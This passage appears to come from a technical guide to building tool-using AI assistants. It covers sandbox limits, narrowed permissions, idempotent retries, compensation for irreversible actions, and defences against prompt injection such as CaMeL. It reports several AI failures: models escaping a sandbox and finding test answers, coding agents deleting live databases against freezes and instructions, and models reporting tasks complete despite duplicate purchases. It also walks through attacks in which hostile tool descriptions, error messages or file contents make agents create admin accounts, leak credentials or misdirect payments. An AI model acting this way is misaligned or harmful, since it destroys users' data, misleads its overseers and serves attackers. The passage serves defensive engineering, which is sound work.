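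Varda and Pai's conclusion that the model cannot possibly write code that leaks a key holds for keys that never enter the sandbox. However, a service might still include a secret in a reply, for instance if the user keeps passwords in a connected notes service, and the code could then leak it.

Keeping credentials out of the model's reach is safer than relying on the model to protect them, as Anthropic's internal tests show. In February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious request for stored cloud credentials, and Claude sent them to an outside address in 24 of 25 attempts. The request came from the user, so the model's defences had no sign of an attack to detect.

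Some programs need to make ordinary web requests, for example because they use an existing library. A proxy outside the sandbox can add the key to these requests as they leave. Anthropic does this for programmers who run Claude Code on its servers. The sandbox contains only a limited credential for the proxy. The proxy checks each request, for example to confirm that it would change only the permitted branch of the project, then attaches the real token and forwards the request to GitHub.

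Such a proxy has to determine whether each request is harmless, and many parts of a web request can change its meaning. Varda and colleagues consider it easier to write a small function that offers only the permitted operation. Anyone who builds a new assistant around a few known services should probably write such functions and use the proxy only for libraries that need it.

### Limits for one request

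Before the Dallas program starts, the supervisor could set limits like these:

```
tools:      players.lookup, flights.search, seats.roomiest
changes:    none
network:    closed
calls:      200
time:       60 seconds
memory:     128 MB
spending:   $0
expires:    when the request ends
```

The page loop shows why one limit isn't enough. If a faulty flight search always returned page 1 as the next page, the `while` loop would never end. A limit on processor time might take a very long time to stop it, because the program would spend nearly all its time waiting for replies. The limits on calls and elapsed time would stop it much sooner. The memory limit would also help, since the list of flights grows on every pass.

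The sandbox enforces some of these limits. The Linux kernel can cap a container's memory and processor use, and Firecracker can also slow down disk and network traffic. Wasmtime, a WebAssembly runtime, has two ways to interrupt a program. One gives the program a supply of "fuel" that it uses up as it runs, which is precise but slows the program down. The other, which Fiasco and colleagues chose, makes the program check periodically whether it should stop.

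The supervisor has to count calls and spending itself and keep the totals where the generated program can't change them. With the five sample flights, the Dallas program makes eight calls: one for the player, two for the pages and five for the seats. With 40 flights it might make 50, so a limit of 200 leaves plenty of room. The limit should cover the whole request, because if the count restarted with every repair, three attempts could make 600 calls.

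Spending limits need more care because a program can send several requests at once. Suppose the limit is $400 and a program sends two $300 bookings at the same moment. If the supervisor deducts money only when a booking succeeds, both pass the check. It should reserve the $300 before it sends the first request and release the money if the booking fails. A limit can also stop a program halfway, for instance after it has paid for a flight but not the seat, so the assistant needs a way to deal with unfinished work.

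### Permissions narrowed to the request

When a user connects a service, the service usually asks which permissions to grant. Cloudflare's MCP server then gives the assistant a token that covers only those permissions. But people connect a service once and use it for months. An assistant that has been allowed to read email, send email and book flights has all three permissions even when the user asks about tomorrow's weather.

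The supervisor can narrow permissions further for each request by leaving out bindings. The Dallas program gets `flights.search` but not `flights.book`, because the user asked to find a flight. If the user later says "book the cheapest", the assistant can run another program with a booking binding. The supervisor could fix the flight, the passenger and the highest price in advance, so that the program can make only that purchase.

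Developers can also narrow inputs and replies. A program that looks for a free afternoon needs the times when the user is busy, but not the names of the people the user is meeting. A developer could therefore offer `calendar.busy_times(week)` instead of access to every calendar entry. Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an assistant for office work, offers three levels of access to a folder: reading only, reading and writing, and reading and writing without deleting. It also gives each session its own limited token, which can be cancelled without affecting the user's login.

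The model can propose which tools a request needs permission to use, but ordinary software should check that list against fixed rules before the program starts. One rule might be that answering a question never requires a tool that sends messages or makes payments. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of AI for programming, describes a system called Progent that makes permissions programmable, so they can depend on context.

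Narrow permissions sometimes block useful work, for instance if the supervisor leaves the player directory off the list of permitted tools because the Dallas request seems to be about flights. The assistant should then ask for the missing permission rather than let the model guess the player's height. Permitting extra read-only tools adds little risk when their data is harmless, but the rule should be much stricter for tools that pay, send, publish or delete.

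### Harm through permitted calls

Even a perfectly confined program can misuse a service it is allowed to call. If the program that ignores the aircraft's layout has permission to book, it buys a seat with too little legroom on K205 without opening any forbidden file or contacting any forbidden address. Similarly, a program with permission to send email can send a private contract to the wrong person.

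Tan and colleagues study a related problem called the confused deputy, in which a program uses its own legitimate permissions on behalf of somebody who lacks them. For example, a tool that may read private files might return one because a stranger's web page contained instructions that led the model to ask for it. The team planted recognisable values in the files, settings and inputs of real MCP servers and then called their tools. In 12 of the 33 projects that ran in this test, planted values appeared in replies that a model would read. Some of these cases may have been harmless, since a tool can repeat its input.

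The sandbox around the generated program doesn't confine the MCP servers that the program uses. An MCP server on a user's computer often has that user's full access to files and the network, and the supervisor passes requests to it from outside the sandbox. Anthropic moved local MCP servers out of Claude Cowork's virtual machine, partly because some of them had to work with other software on the computer. A builder who isolates the program still has to decide how far to trust each server.

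Narrower permissions reduce the damage a permitted call can do. Further protection requires tracking where private data may flow, asking the user before important actions, and making actions reversible where possible.

### Failures on record

Anthropic's 2026 account of its products describes several boundaries that failed. Claude Code wasn't supposed to run code from a newly opened folder until the user agreed to trust the folder. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, the company received reports of three flaws that let code run before the user had agreed.

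A sandbox that allows connections only to approved addresses can still leak files, because approving an address allows everything a program can do there. Claude Cowork relied on such a list to keep files from leaving, and the list included Anthropic's own API, which the product needs to work. An outside report showed that a user's files could be sent through that API to a stranger's Anthropic account. "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated," Anthropic writes. The company now also checks that requests to the API belong to the current session.

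Anthropic reports that Claude models have also escaped a sandbox to complete a task and found the answers to tests they were meant to solve themselves. So a boundary can fail even without an attacker, because a capable model may try methods its developers never considered.

In Anthropic's experience, widely used parts such as gVisor and the hypervisors were dependable, but the proxy it wrote itself failed. This is one company's account, and it can include only failures that somebody noticed. The survey that describes Progent also mentions flaws in containers, which are widely used, that let malicious code reach files outside. Still, it makes sense for a builder to spend most of the review on the supervisor, the bindings and the settings, which are new and which few outsiders have examined.

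Willison (2026), who writes about software and AI, complains that makers of sandboxing products rarely document them thoroughly, so buyers struggle to know how far to trust them. Strong isolation can also hide problems from the customer. Companies that used Claude Cowork found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside its virtual machine. In response, Anthropic gives administrators logs afterwards but no live view.

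A builder can test for wrong settings by running a harmless program in the live sandbox with the same permissions as a user's program. The program should try to open a file outside its folder, read the supervisor's environment variables, contact an outside address and a machine on the internal network, call a tool that isn't on its list, and exceed each limit. Every attempt should fail. The test has to run inside the sandbox because the live system can fail to apply a configuration file that looks correct, and the builder has to repeat it after each change to the system.

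## Handling failures part-way through and actions that cannot be undone

The user reads the list of flights to Dallas and replies "book the cheapest". The assistant writes a program that buys a ticket for K422, reserves the roomy seat and puts the trip in the calendar:

```python
ticket = flights.book(flight="K422", passenger=user_id)
seats.reserve(booking=ticket["ref"], seat="7C")
calendar.add(date="2026-10-20", title="K422 to Dallas, " + ticket["ref"])
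```

The airline receives the first request, charges $140 and issues ticket A1. Its reply gets lost, so the program stops with a timeout error. The assistant has no booking number and the calendar is empty, so it runs the program again. The airline can't tell that the new request repeats the first one, and it sells a second ticket, B2. This time all three steps succeed. The assistant reports a ticket, a seat and a calendar entry, but the user has paid for two tickets.

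Rerunning a program is harmless only if it hasn't changed anything yet. To make a purchase safe to repeat, the caller can attach a request key, an identifier that stays the same whenever it sends the same request:

```python
ticket = flights.book(flight="K422", passenger=user_id, key="trip-81-ticket")
```

The airline stores the request's key with ticket A1. If another request arrives with the same key, the airline returns A1 instead of selling another ticket. Programmers call a request idempotent if repeating it has no further effect.

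If an assistant makes 1,000 bookings and 1 per cent of the replies get lost, ten purchases go through without the program receiving confirmation. If the program repeats those bookings without checking whether they went through, it buys ten unwanted tickets for $1,400. Request keys prevent this by letting the airline recognise a repeated request. An assistant that never reran anything would also avoid duplicates, but the user would have no ticket whenever a request got lost on its way to the airline. The program gets the same timeout error whether the request or the reply was lost.

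### Why looking first isn't always enough

An assistant can also check whether the first purchase went through before it tries again. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested how well this works with nine models and six simulated services, including billing, email and support tickets. Li made requests fail in various ways and kept a hidden record of every change, so duplicates were easy to count. The models called the tools directly and could read each error before acting.

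When the request arrived but the reply was lost, the six strongest models made a duplicate in only 0.5 per cent of cases, because they nearly always checked for the original before retrying. Two weaker models made duplicates in 18 per cent of cases. The strongest models made duplicates far more often when the original request was delayed (56 per cent) or when the network delivered it twice (74 per cent). GPT-6 Astra had the lowest duplicate rate for delayed requests, at 25 per cent.

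The check fails when a request is delayed, because there is nothing to find yet. The program might give up waiting after 30 seconds, find no booking at 40 seconds and send a second request for a ticket at 45. If the first request takes effect at 90 seconds, the user has two tickets. Li proves that checking alone can't prevent this unless the service guarantees a maximum delay. Until the delayed request takes effect, the program can't distinguish it from a lost request, which it would have to send again.

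Waiting helps if the delay is short and known. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before checking avoided duplicates in 99 per cent of cases. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even waiting an hour raised success to only 84 per cent, and the average task took 50 minutes. Request keys attached by software around the model achieved 94 per cent success in a minute and a half.

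Most of the services in the test didn't accept keys at first. When Li changed them to accept a key with every write, duplicates across all the faults fell from 28 to 4 per cent. The models attached keys in 98 per cent of cases. The remaining duplicates came from models that left the key out of the first attempt or changed it for the second, for instance by adding "-retry1".

A generated program can easily make the same mistake by creating a new random key for each retry. It is safer for the supervisor to create one key for each intended purchase and keep it when the model rewrites the program.

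Li's results also suggest that retry loops are dangerous without idempotency keys. When software repeated failed requests without informing the model, the share of tasks completed without a duplicate fell from 72 to 50 per cent. A retry loop in a generated program similarly hides the retries from the model, which sees no output until the program ends. The user may not learn of a duplicate either, because the model reported the task as complete in 90 per cent of the cases with one. Li worked alone and used simulated services, so real rates may differ, but the argument about delayed requests applies to any service.

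### What each means of recovery needs

| Means | In the booking program | What the service must offer | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading before writing | Look for a K422 booking before buying one | An up-to-date list of bookings | The first request is still on its way |
| Dry run | Test the purchase without buying | A test mode for the real operation | The fare changes before the purchase |
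| Request key | Send the same key with every repeat | A stored record of keys and results | The key changes between attempts |
| Shared transaction | Make all three changes or none | A commit protocol that all three services follow | One service doesn't follow it |
| Compensating action | Cancel the ticket if the seat is gone | A way to cancel | Cancelling costs money or isn't possible |
| Saved progress | Continue from the seat after a crash | A key or a lookup for the step in doubt | The crash comes before the record |
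| Staging | Hold the calendar entry until the rest has succeeded | Nothing | A later step needs the real reply |

A shared transaction would be the cleanest solution. In its usual form, two-phase commit, a coordinator asks every service to prepare its change and guarantee that it can complete it. If they all do, the coordinator tells them to go ahead. Otherwise, they all drop the change. Databases inside one company often work this way. But Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Atomix* that ordinary web APIs and mail servers don't provide such a protocol, and that software outside the services can't make up for its absence. An airline also has little reason to offer one, because it would have to hold a seat until a stranger's program confirmed or cancelled, and it couldn't sell that seat to anyone else if the program crashed.

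In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed an alternative for databases called a saga. Each step takes effect immediately and has a compensating action that makes up for it. If the calendar step fails permanently and the user wants all or nothing, the program releases the seat before cancelling the ticket, because the seat belongs to the ticket. However, the airline may keep a cancellation fee, and the program cannot unsend an email.

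Saved progress lets an assistant continue after a crash instead of starting again. The supervisor should record each request and its key before sending it, and the result afterwards. If it recorded only results, a crash just after a purchase would leave that purchase unrecorded. The model may also have rewritten the program by the time it runs again, so the record has to identify the purchase itself rather than the line of code that made it.

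### Undoing actions afterwards

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is an early proposal for software that makes a language model's actions reversible. It argues that people find it easier to judge the result of an action than to read the code beforehand, so the assistant could act first if the user could undo the action afterwards. For actions that can't be undone, it proposes limiting the possible harm in advance, mainly through narrow permissions, which it calls damage confinement.

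To undo changes to databases and files, GoEX can keep the old version until the user accepts the new one. For web services, it looks in a table for a call that reverses the action or asks the model to suggest one, then records whether the suggestion worked. A wrong suggestion may therefore do harm once before it is recorded as a failure. Developers who need a guarantee can fill in the table themselves. Patil's team presented a design and working software but no measurements of how often undo succeeds.

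Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, built sagas into existing assistant software. Their system logs every tool call. If a call fails, it tries again, then looks for an alternative, and if neither works, runs the compensating actions in reverse order. A service can name the opposite of each tool in its MCP record, so that `book_flight` points to `cancel_flight`, and if it doesn't, a language model guesses the opposite.

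On simulated airline customer service, RAC succeeded in 97 per cent of tasks, compared with 82 per cent for a plain assistant. SagaLLM, an earlier system that plans the whole task in advance, also reached 97 per cent. Success included handing the customer to a human without leaving a mess, and RAC fully completed 81 per cent. A harder test asked for flights for three people and made the third booking fail, so the assistant had to cancel the first two. RAC managed this in two of three runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash and in none of three with GPT-5.4. (Perera and colleagues left out AppWorld because they took it to be read-only, although its tasks include transferring money.)

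Three runs are too few to compare the models, but a clearer weakness is that RAC is designed to assume a tool has no side effects if it finds no compensating action. That is often true of a search, but sending an email has no compensating action either, and actions that cannot be undone need the most care.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of assistants that keep information between sessions, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works.

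### Holding actions back

Atomix, the system that Mohammadi and colleagues built, treats actions differently according to whether they can be undone. It makes refundable reservations immediately and cancels them if the task fails. It holds emails and other irreversible actions until the rest of the task has succeeded, and meanwhile tells the model that they are queued.

The team tested this with 500 emails that the assistant should not send because the task had failed or something had changed. Atomix sent none, whereas a saga sent 400. All the methods delivered another 500 emails that were supposed to go out. Two older methods also stopped every unwanted email, but they needed 30 to 50 lines of extra code per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix. Atomix's protection depends on correct labels. When the team deliberately labelled email as reversible, Atomix sent 300 of the 500 unwanted emails.

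Atomix had less of an advantage in recovering from faults. In a simulated shop where 30 per cent of calls failed, it completed 17 of 30 tasks cleanly, while a simpler method that returns to a saved point and retries completed 16. The other methods completed at most two.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that goes further and holds back nearly everything. It makes changes to a copy of the user's files and puts outgoing messages in an outbox. At the end, it checks all the changes together and releases or discards them. This can catch harm that isn't visible in any single call. In one test, a clean-up command stayed inside its permitted folder but would have deleted far too many files, and Cordon discarded the deletions because their number exceeded a limit.

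Cordon stopped all 45 risky tasks in the team's test, while a set of existing defences stopped 14. The team designed the tasks around the kinds of harm that Cordon checks for, which makes the perfect score less impressive. The results for undoing file changes are more convincing. Cordon discarded a failed step in about 4 milliseconds, and work could continue correctly in all 15 trials. Restoring files with Git, the usual tool for tracking versions of code, typically left 73 differences behind, and work couldn't continue in any trial. With an added clean-up command, work could continue in 12 of 15 trials.

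*Agentic Transaction* (August 2026) proposes making a task final only if it meets set conditions, and otherwise reversing its effects or compensating for them.

Staging every action works better for files than for bookings. The second line of the booking program needs the ticket number, which doesn't exist until the airline has sold the ticket. The supervisor can hold the calendar entry and a confirmation email, but it has to let the purchase through. If a task needs two irreversible purchases, the second may fail after the first has gone through. The program should therefore do its lookups and refundable reservations first and leave the irreversible steps until last.

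### Marking the calls that change something

All these methods require the software to identify which calls have side effects. In the old Bixby, developers declared a type for each action, such as Search for a lookup, Calculation for working something out, or Commit for an action that changed something outside Bixby. The planner could therefore find the side effects in a plan before running it. It could safely try two readings of "Japan" if both led only to searches, but not if both led to a purchase. Because plans couldn't loop, the maximum number of commits was also known in advance.

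Software that examines a program before it runs often can't tell what the program will change. In Python, `flights.search` and `flights.book` are both ordinary function calls. A reader can guess the difference from the names, but a name like `calendar.sync` might cover anything from reading entries to deleting them. A loop that pays every invoice in a list could make three payments or 3,000, depending on how many invoices a service returns when the program runs.

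MCP lets a service mark a tool as read-only, destructive or idempotent, but these marks are only hints, as Li notes of the idempotent one. They may be wrong, and they are lost if the software that writes the stubs doesn't copy them. A developer should keep a separate list of labels in the supervisor and treat any unlabelled tool as irreversible, the opposite of RAC's assumption. The supervisor can then repeat lookups freely, attach keys to writes and ask the user before making an irreversible call.

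### A database deleted in nine seconds

The best-documented recent losses involve coding assistants, which have wider access than an assistant that books flights. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 an assistant from the software company Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, an entrepreneur who was testing the assistant. The database held records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes, but this evidently didn't block the assistant's access to the database.

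PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, lost its live database in April 2026. Its developers were using Cursor, a coding assistant, with Claude Opus 4.6 for routine work in a test environment. According to TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, the assistant had instructions not to run destructive commands unless asked.

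When a login didn't match, the assistant decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. SC Media reports that it used an access token with broad permissions and a single command to Railway's API. The volume contained the live database and its backups, and Tom's Hardware reports that the deletion took nine seconds. A request key would not have prevented the loss, because the call ran only once and worked as designed.

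Accounts of the recovery differ. TechRepublic says that PocketOS restored its database from a three-month-old backup, and TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* describes staff rebuilding what they could by hand. SC Media says that Railway restored the data within an hour. These reports probably describe different stages, with PocketOS using the old backup until Railway recovered the newer data. The hour is unlikely to have started at the deletion, because Railway at first seemed unable to recover anything.

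The deletion could have been reversible from the start. Railway already had a delayed delete, which keeps data for 48 hours after a customer deletes it, but its chief executive, Jake Cooper, confirmed that the API operation the assistant used lacked this delay. Railway has since extended the delay to more of its operations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*. Such a delay protects customers even when the assistant has the wrong permissions and ignores its instructions, but only the service can provide it.

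## Protecting the program from hostile data

A delayed delete limits the damage from an assistant's own mistakes. An attacker can also cause mistakes by putting text where the assistant will fetch it. Prompt injection is text in retrieved data that a language model treats as an instruction. It works because the model receives the user's request and the retrieved data as one stream of tokens. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, writes that no known method reliably makes a model follow the instructions in one part of that stream and treat the rest only as data.

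### Two routes from the data to the outcome

In code mode, hostile text can reach the model and change the code it writes. The text can also stay inside the program, which passes it to another service as a value.

Suppose the seat guide publishes travellers' comments, and the Dallas program prints the comment on each recommended seat next to the price. One comment is worded like another request from the user. The model reads it with the rest of the output and writes a second program that sends the user's travel plans to a stranger. The earlier version avoids this because it prints only prices, flight numbers and pitches. But a flight number is also text, so the program should check that it is a letter and three digits before printing it. The model also reads tool descriptions and error messages while it writes code, and an attacker can use either in the same way.

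The other route doesn't involve the model at all. Suppose the seat guide accepts searches as text, and the program builds one from the flight's record:

```python
seats.query("aircraft = '" + flight["aircraft"] + "'")
```

The aircraft field normally holds something like "A321". If somebody has added a quotation mark and an extra condition, the guide runs a different search and might return the roomiest seat on any aircraft, which would make a cramped flight look suitable. The earlier call, `seats.roomiest(aircraft=...)`, is safer because the guide treats the whole value as the name of an aircraft. Pasting values into an operating-system command is also dangerous, because added text can change what the command does.

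An attacker who can change a recipient field doesn't need a quotation mark. Suppose the user asks for help with boarding, and the program sends the passenger's name and booking number to the contact address in the flight's record. If an attacker has changed that address, the attacker receives the message. No model reads the address, so a model better at recognising prompt injection wouldn't prevent this.

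Many tools could do harm in these ways. Of the 1,127 tools Tan and colleagues profiled, 886 declared capabilities the team classed as security-sensitive.

### Attacks on generated programs

Felendler and colleagues list 16 classes of attack on code mode, in five phases:

| Phase | Classes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Finding tools | 2 | A file name that contains an instruction |
| Writing the program | 2 | An error message that asks for different code |
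| Running the program | 3 | A value that changes a query |
| Returning the result | 3 | A reply with false permissions |
| Effects on the system | 6 | Leaked data or exhausted memory |

The last six are consequences of a successful attack, so the list contains ten ways in.

The team demonstrated four attacks on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. They built a server with tools for querying a database of door passes, adding users and granting access to doors. They altered one part of the server for each attack.

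Two attacks used misleading descriptions. In one, the description of a file in the tools folder contained an instruction to reverse the user's condition. When the user asked who had access to door C, the program searched for people with access to other doors. In the other, a tool's description contained an instruction to refresh the session right after connecting, but refreshing cancelled the connection. Every program failed, and the model kept writing new ones endlessly. A limit on attempts would have stopped this.

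Another attack used the repair loop. A tool returned correct information and then raised an error whose message contained an instruction to create a new administrator account. The model's next program created the account, gave it access to every door and only then ran the user's query. The program called only permitted tools, so the sandbox did not block it. To prevent this, the supervisor can replace a service's error message with a fixed code, such as "invalid input", before the model sees it, but the model then has less information for repairing the program.

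A developer can read each tool's description when connecting a service, store that version and have software report any change. Checking for changes matters because, as Felendler and colleagues note, some attackers publish a harmless tool and alter it once people trust it. Rai found that a false description can also mislead a router, the small model that chooses tools for the main one. When an attacker's tool was described as necessary for every task, a general-purpose language model acting as the router selected it in all 39 tasks. When the tool had either of two milder descriptions, the model never selected it. Rai concludes that a router's choice should never count as permission to use a tool.

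### A correct program and the wrong record

The remaining attack demonstrated is the hardest to detect. A user asked which doors Emma could open. The program called a tool that looks up a person's passkey by name, then searched the database for the doors it opens. The attacker had altered the lookup tool to return the passkey of another user, John. The search worked, and the assistant reported John's doors as Emma's.

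Someone reading this program would find nothing wrong with it, because it looks up the right name in the right tool and joins the right tables. Most of the checks on generated programs would also miss the fault. John's passkey is valid, so it passes schema validation, and a test on sample data doesn't involve the altered tool. A second program by a different model would probably call the same tool and give the same wrong answer. A log would show the passkey, but only someone who knew Emma's would notice the error.

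Checking the passkey against an independent source could work. If the database also stores each passkey's owner, the program can look up the owner through another tool and stop unless the owner is Emma. Asking the first tool to return a name along with the passkey would catch an accidental mix-up but not an attack, because the attacker could return the name "Emma" too.

In the Dallas request, a false height for Shaquille O'Neal in the player directory could make the program recommend the cramped seat on K205. The model has information about his approximate height, so it could write an assertion to catch this error, but it has no such information about Emma's passkey.

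### Whether code mode is riskier

The wrong passkey and the error message could also work as attacks on direct tool calling, although Felendler and colleagues list them as affecting only code mode. With direct tool calling, the model would receive the same wrong passkey and could put it into the same search. It would also read the error message, and if it had a tool for adding users, it could call that tool next. These two attacks are therefore not convincing evidence for their conclusion that code mode introduces dangers that direct tool calling doesn't have.

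The paper reports similar success rates for the two models but doesn't give the rates or the number of attempts. The demonstrations show that the attacks are possible, which helps developers decide what to defend against, but they can't show how often the attacks work.

In a pilot using Qwen, Rai planted instructions in tools' results and checked a simulated company's records for harm. Attacks succeeded in 16 of 108 runs with direct tool calling (14.8 per cent) and 10 of 108 in code mode (9.3 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reliably detecting a difference of this size would take more than 500 independent runs per design, and Rai's runs were not fully independent because they came from only six tasks. Only one style of attack worked, so the pilot can't show much about the others.

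No attack succeeded when a router was placed in front of code mode. Rai attributes this mainly to the router passing on only two or three tools per task, which usually put the attacker's goal out of reach. The result is therefore better evidence for narrow permissions than for routers.

The choice of model can make a far bigger difference than Rai observed. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants that call tools directly or through other assistants, using 949 attacks on each of five models. Without special protection, 36.1 per cent succeeded against GPT-4.1 and none against GPT-5.5, so Felendler's results for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 may not apply to newer models. But the attacks came from a public collection, and the paper warns that in a large trial, attackers who adapted their methods had some success against every leading model.

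A fair comparison would test both designs against the same attacks on current models, let the attacker adapt to each design, and include attacks that use false values as well as instructions. Until someone does this, a builder has little reason to choose between the designs on security grounds alone.

Felendler and colleagues propose protecting code mode by inspecting the code, running it in isolation and having a separate language model look for hostile text before and after the run. They report that these defences blocked every demonstrated attack, but they didn't test them against attackers who knew about them. Willison objects to using one model to guard another. He argues that even a detector that catches 99 per cent of attacks is inadequate, because an attacker will look for the 1 per cent that get through.

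### Writing the program before reading any data

A generated program can also be a defence, because software can decide the steps before any hostile text arrives. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), where the idea originated, proposed dividing an assistant between two models. One model receives the user's request and controls the tools, but leaves all reading of retrieved text to a second model that has no tools.

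Willison's design still lets an attacker change the details of an action. If the user asks the assistant to send a document to Bob, whose address is in some meeting notes, the second model has to find the address. An attacker who can edit the notes can make the second model return a different address, and the first model sends the document there without seeing the address.

In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues presented Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which closes this gap with a generated program. It works like this:

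1. The planning model writes a program from the user's request and the tool descriptions, before the assistant has fetched any data.
2. A special interpreter runs the program and keeps the replies in variables that the planning model doesn't read.
3. If the program has to make sense of free text, it calls the second model, which must return a value of a declared type, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their restrictions.
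5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that allows or refuses the call.

Suppose the user writes, "Email the details of flight K422 to ana@example.com." The planning model might produce this:

```python
trip = flights.details(flight="K422")
mail.send(to="ana@example.com", body=trip["summary"])
```

The developer's policy for sending mail might be:

```python
def may_send(to):
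    return from_user(to) or in_address_book(to)
```

The address appears in the user's request, so the interpreter has recorded the user as its source. `from_user(to)` is true, and the email goes out. The body came from the airline, which this policy allows. A stricter policy could also check whether Ana may read the body, which would matter if it contained a bank balance.

Now suppose the user writes, "Email the details to the colleague who is meeting me. Her address is in my latest message."

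```python
trip = flights.details(flight="K422")
message = mail.latest()
address = extract("address of the colleague", message)
mail.send(to=address, body=trip["summary"])
```

`extract` stands for a call to the second model. An attacker can send the user a message that arrives last and contains a different address. The second model may return that address, but it can't add a step to the program. The interpreter records that `address` came from a message, and the policy blocks the call because the address came from there and isn't in the address book. The assistant can then show the address to the user and ask for approval.

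The policy would refuse an honest colleague's address too, if it was new, because the interpreter checks only where the address came from.

Ordinary code mode gives part of this protection if the model writes only one program, before seeing any data. That protection ends when the model reads some output and writes another program. This makes a series of short programs, which works well for complicated tasks, harder to protect than a single program.

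### What the protection costs

The usual test for these defences is AgentDojo, a simulated set of office, banking, travel and messaging tools with 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attacker goals. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives CaMeL's published score as 67 per cent of the tasks.

Later tests by others produced lower scores. In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) ran all 97 tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks, and CaMeL completed 49. Some of the failures came from poor plans, which a stronger model might avoid. But in 17 tasks, both CaMeL and the team's own system refused a plan even though there was no attack.

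*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) tested CaMeL on only the banking tasks. With its policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed only 18 of 48 runs with each of two models. With the policies off, it completed about twice as many runs, but a few attacks succeeded.

Their analysis also shows how much protection comes from planning first. In 97 of the 144 combinations of a banking task and an attack, the attack requires a call that the user's task would never need. For example, if the user asks for a summary of recent payments, the program has no step that sends money, so text in a payment record can't make it send any. In the other 47, the program might already contain the call the attacker wants, so the policies have to check its inputs.

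Planning first lowers success even without any policies. Peters-Gill and colleagues switched off CaMeL's policies and tested it on industrial tasks in which one assistant gives work to four specialised ones. CaMeL lowered success by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Because the planning model never sees a reply, good descriptions of return values matter even more than in ordinary code mode. The team had to add these descriptions to every tool, as CaMeL's developers had done.

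The interpreter accepts only part of Python. According to Nikolaou and colleagues, it excludes general `while` loops, so the Dallas program would need another way to fetch all the pages, such as a tool that returns the complete list.

CaMeL also has to run a second model on each piece of free text that the program needs to interpret. Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, estimate from the speed of GPT-4 that ten emails could add more than ten seconds. This figure is out of date and was not measured. Willison points out that the second model can be smaller and cheaper than the planning model, and could even run on the user's own computer. The company that supplies the planning model would then never receive the user's emails.

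### Gaps in the tracking

CaMeL's protection can fail where one assistant passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three assistants that each used CaMeL. One searched a database of job applicants, another sent messages, and a third coordinated the other two. The user asked the system to summarize the applicants and send the summary to Julie on Slack. A hostile entry in the database didn't change the first assistant's program or the coordinator's. But the coordinator pasted the summary into its instruction to the messaging assistant, whose planning model treated the hostile text as part of the request and added a step to email an outside address.

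The remedy is to send the instruction and the data separately. The messaging assistant's planning model receives the instruction "send the supplied text to Julie", and only the assistant's program handles the text. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains a value from a tool.

In the team's 949 attacks per model, an average of 12.9 per cent succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent when each assistant used CaMeL separately, and none with the new rule. On the industrial tasks, the rule lowered the task success rate by another 3.2 percentage points on average. The rule stopped few additional attacks on this benchmark, but the example shows that an attacker who knows about the gap can exploit it. The gap would also affect a travel assistant that gives plain-language instructions to an airline's own assistant.

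Garby and colleagues found gaps in CaMeL's protection within a single program. Suppose a program sets a flag to true and changes it to false only if the user's bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips that line, and the interpreter never marks the flag as private. The program can then send a message that depends on the flag, revealing that the balance is high. CaMeL makes it difficult for an attacker to get such a program written, so this is more a weakness in the guarantee than a likely attack.

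Retries can also leak private data. When CaMeL's policy blocks a program, CaMeL can try again, and whether the policy blocks an attempt may depend on private data. Each attempt can therefore reveal the answer to one yes-or-no question about that data. Twenty answers are enough to identify one of about a million possible account balances.

Tallam and Miller describe leaks that can occur without a forbidden call. If a program requests one forecast from a weather service for each private appointment, the number of requests can reveal how many appointments the user has. A program's running time, or whether it stops with an error, can also reveal private information.

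Garby's team responded to the gaps they found by designing a small programming language that tracks the origin of every value. They verified its guarantees with proof-checking software. An assistant built with the language did about as well on the banking tasks as CaMeL without policies, and only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. The guarantees hold only if the developer labels the data sources correctly and puts checks on every sensitive tool. Even then, some information can leak through whether a program finishes.

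CaMeLoT, built by Nikolaou and colleagues, adds a check before the program runs. It maps the program's possible paths and tests rules against all of them. For the second email above, it would find that a value from a message reaches the recipient field and reject the program before the assistant called any service. It can then describe the faulty path to the planning model and ask for a new program.

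CaMeLoT can also enforce rules about order, such as requiring the program to release or pay for every seat it reserves. Checking each call separately can't easily do this. In a simulated security office, CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The team had chosen most of the rules because CaMeL couldn't express them, so the result doesn't measure how often such rules matter in practice. CaMeLoT could fully check 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies for AgentDojo in advance. Most of the others depended on facts known only when the program runs, such as who can read a shared file at that moment.

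### Requests that leave the steps to the data

All these systems have trouble when the user wants the assistant to do what a document says. The two successful attacks in the 1,296 runs came from the same request, to read a file and make the payment it described. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment. Garby's language lets a program declare that it trusts a value, and the model had done this for the file. Removing that option blocked the attack but also made the legitimate version of the task impossible. CaMeL's developers had met the same case and excluded it from the attacks their system was meant to prevent.

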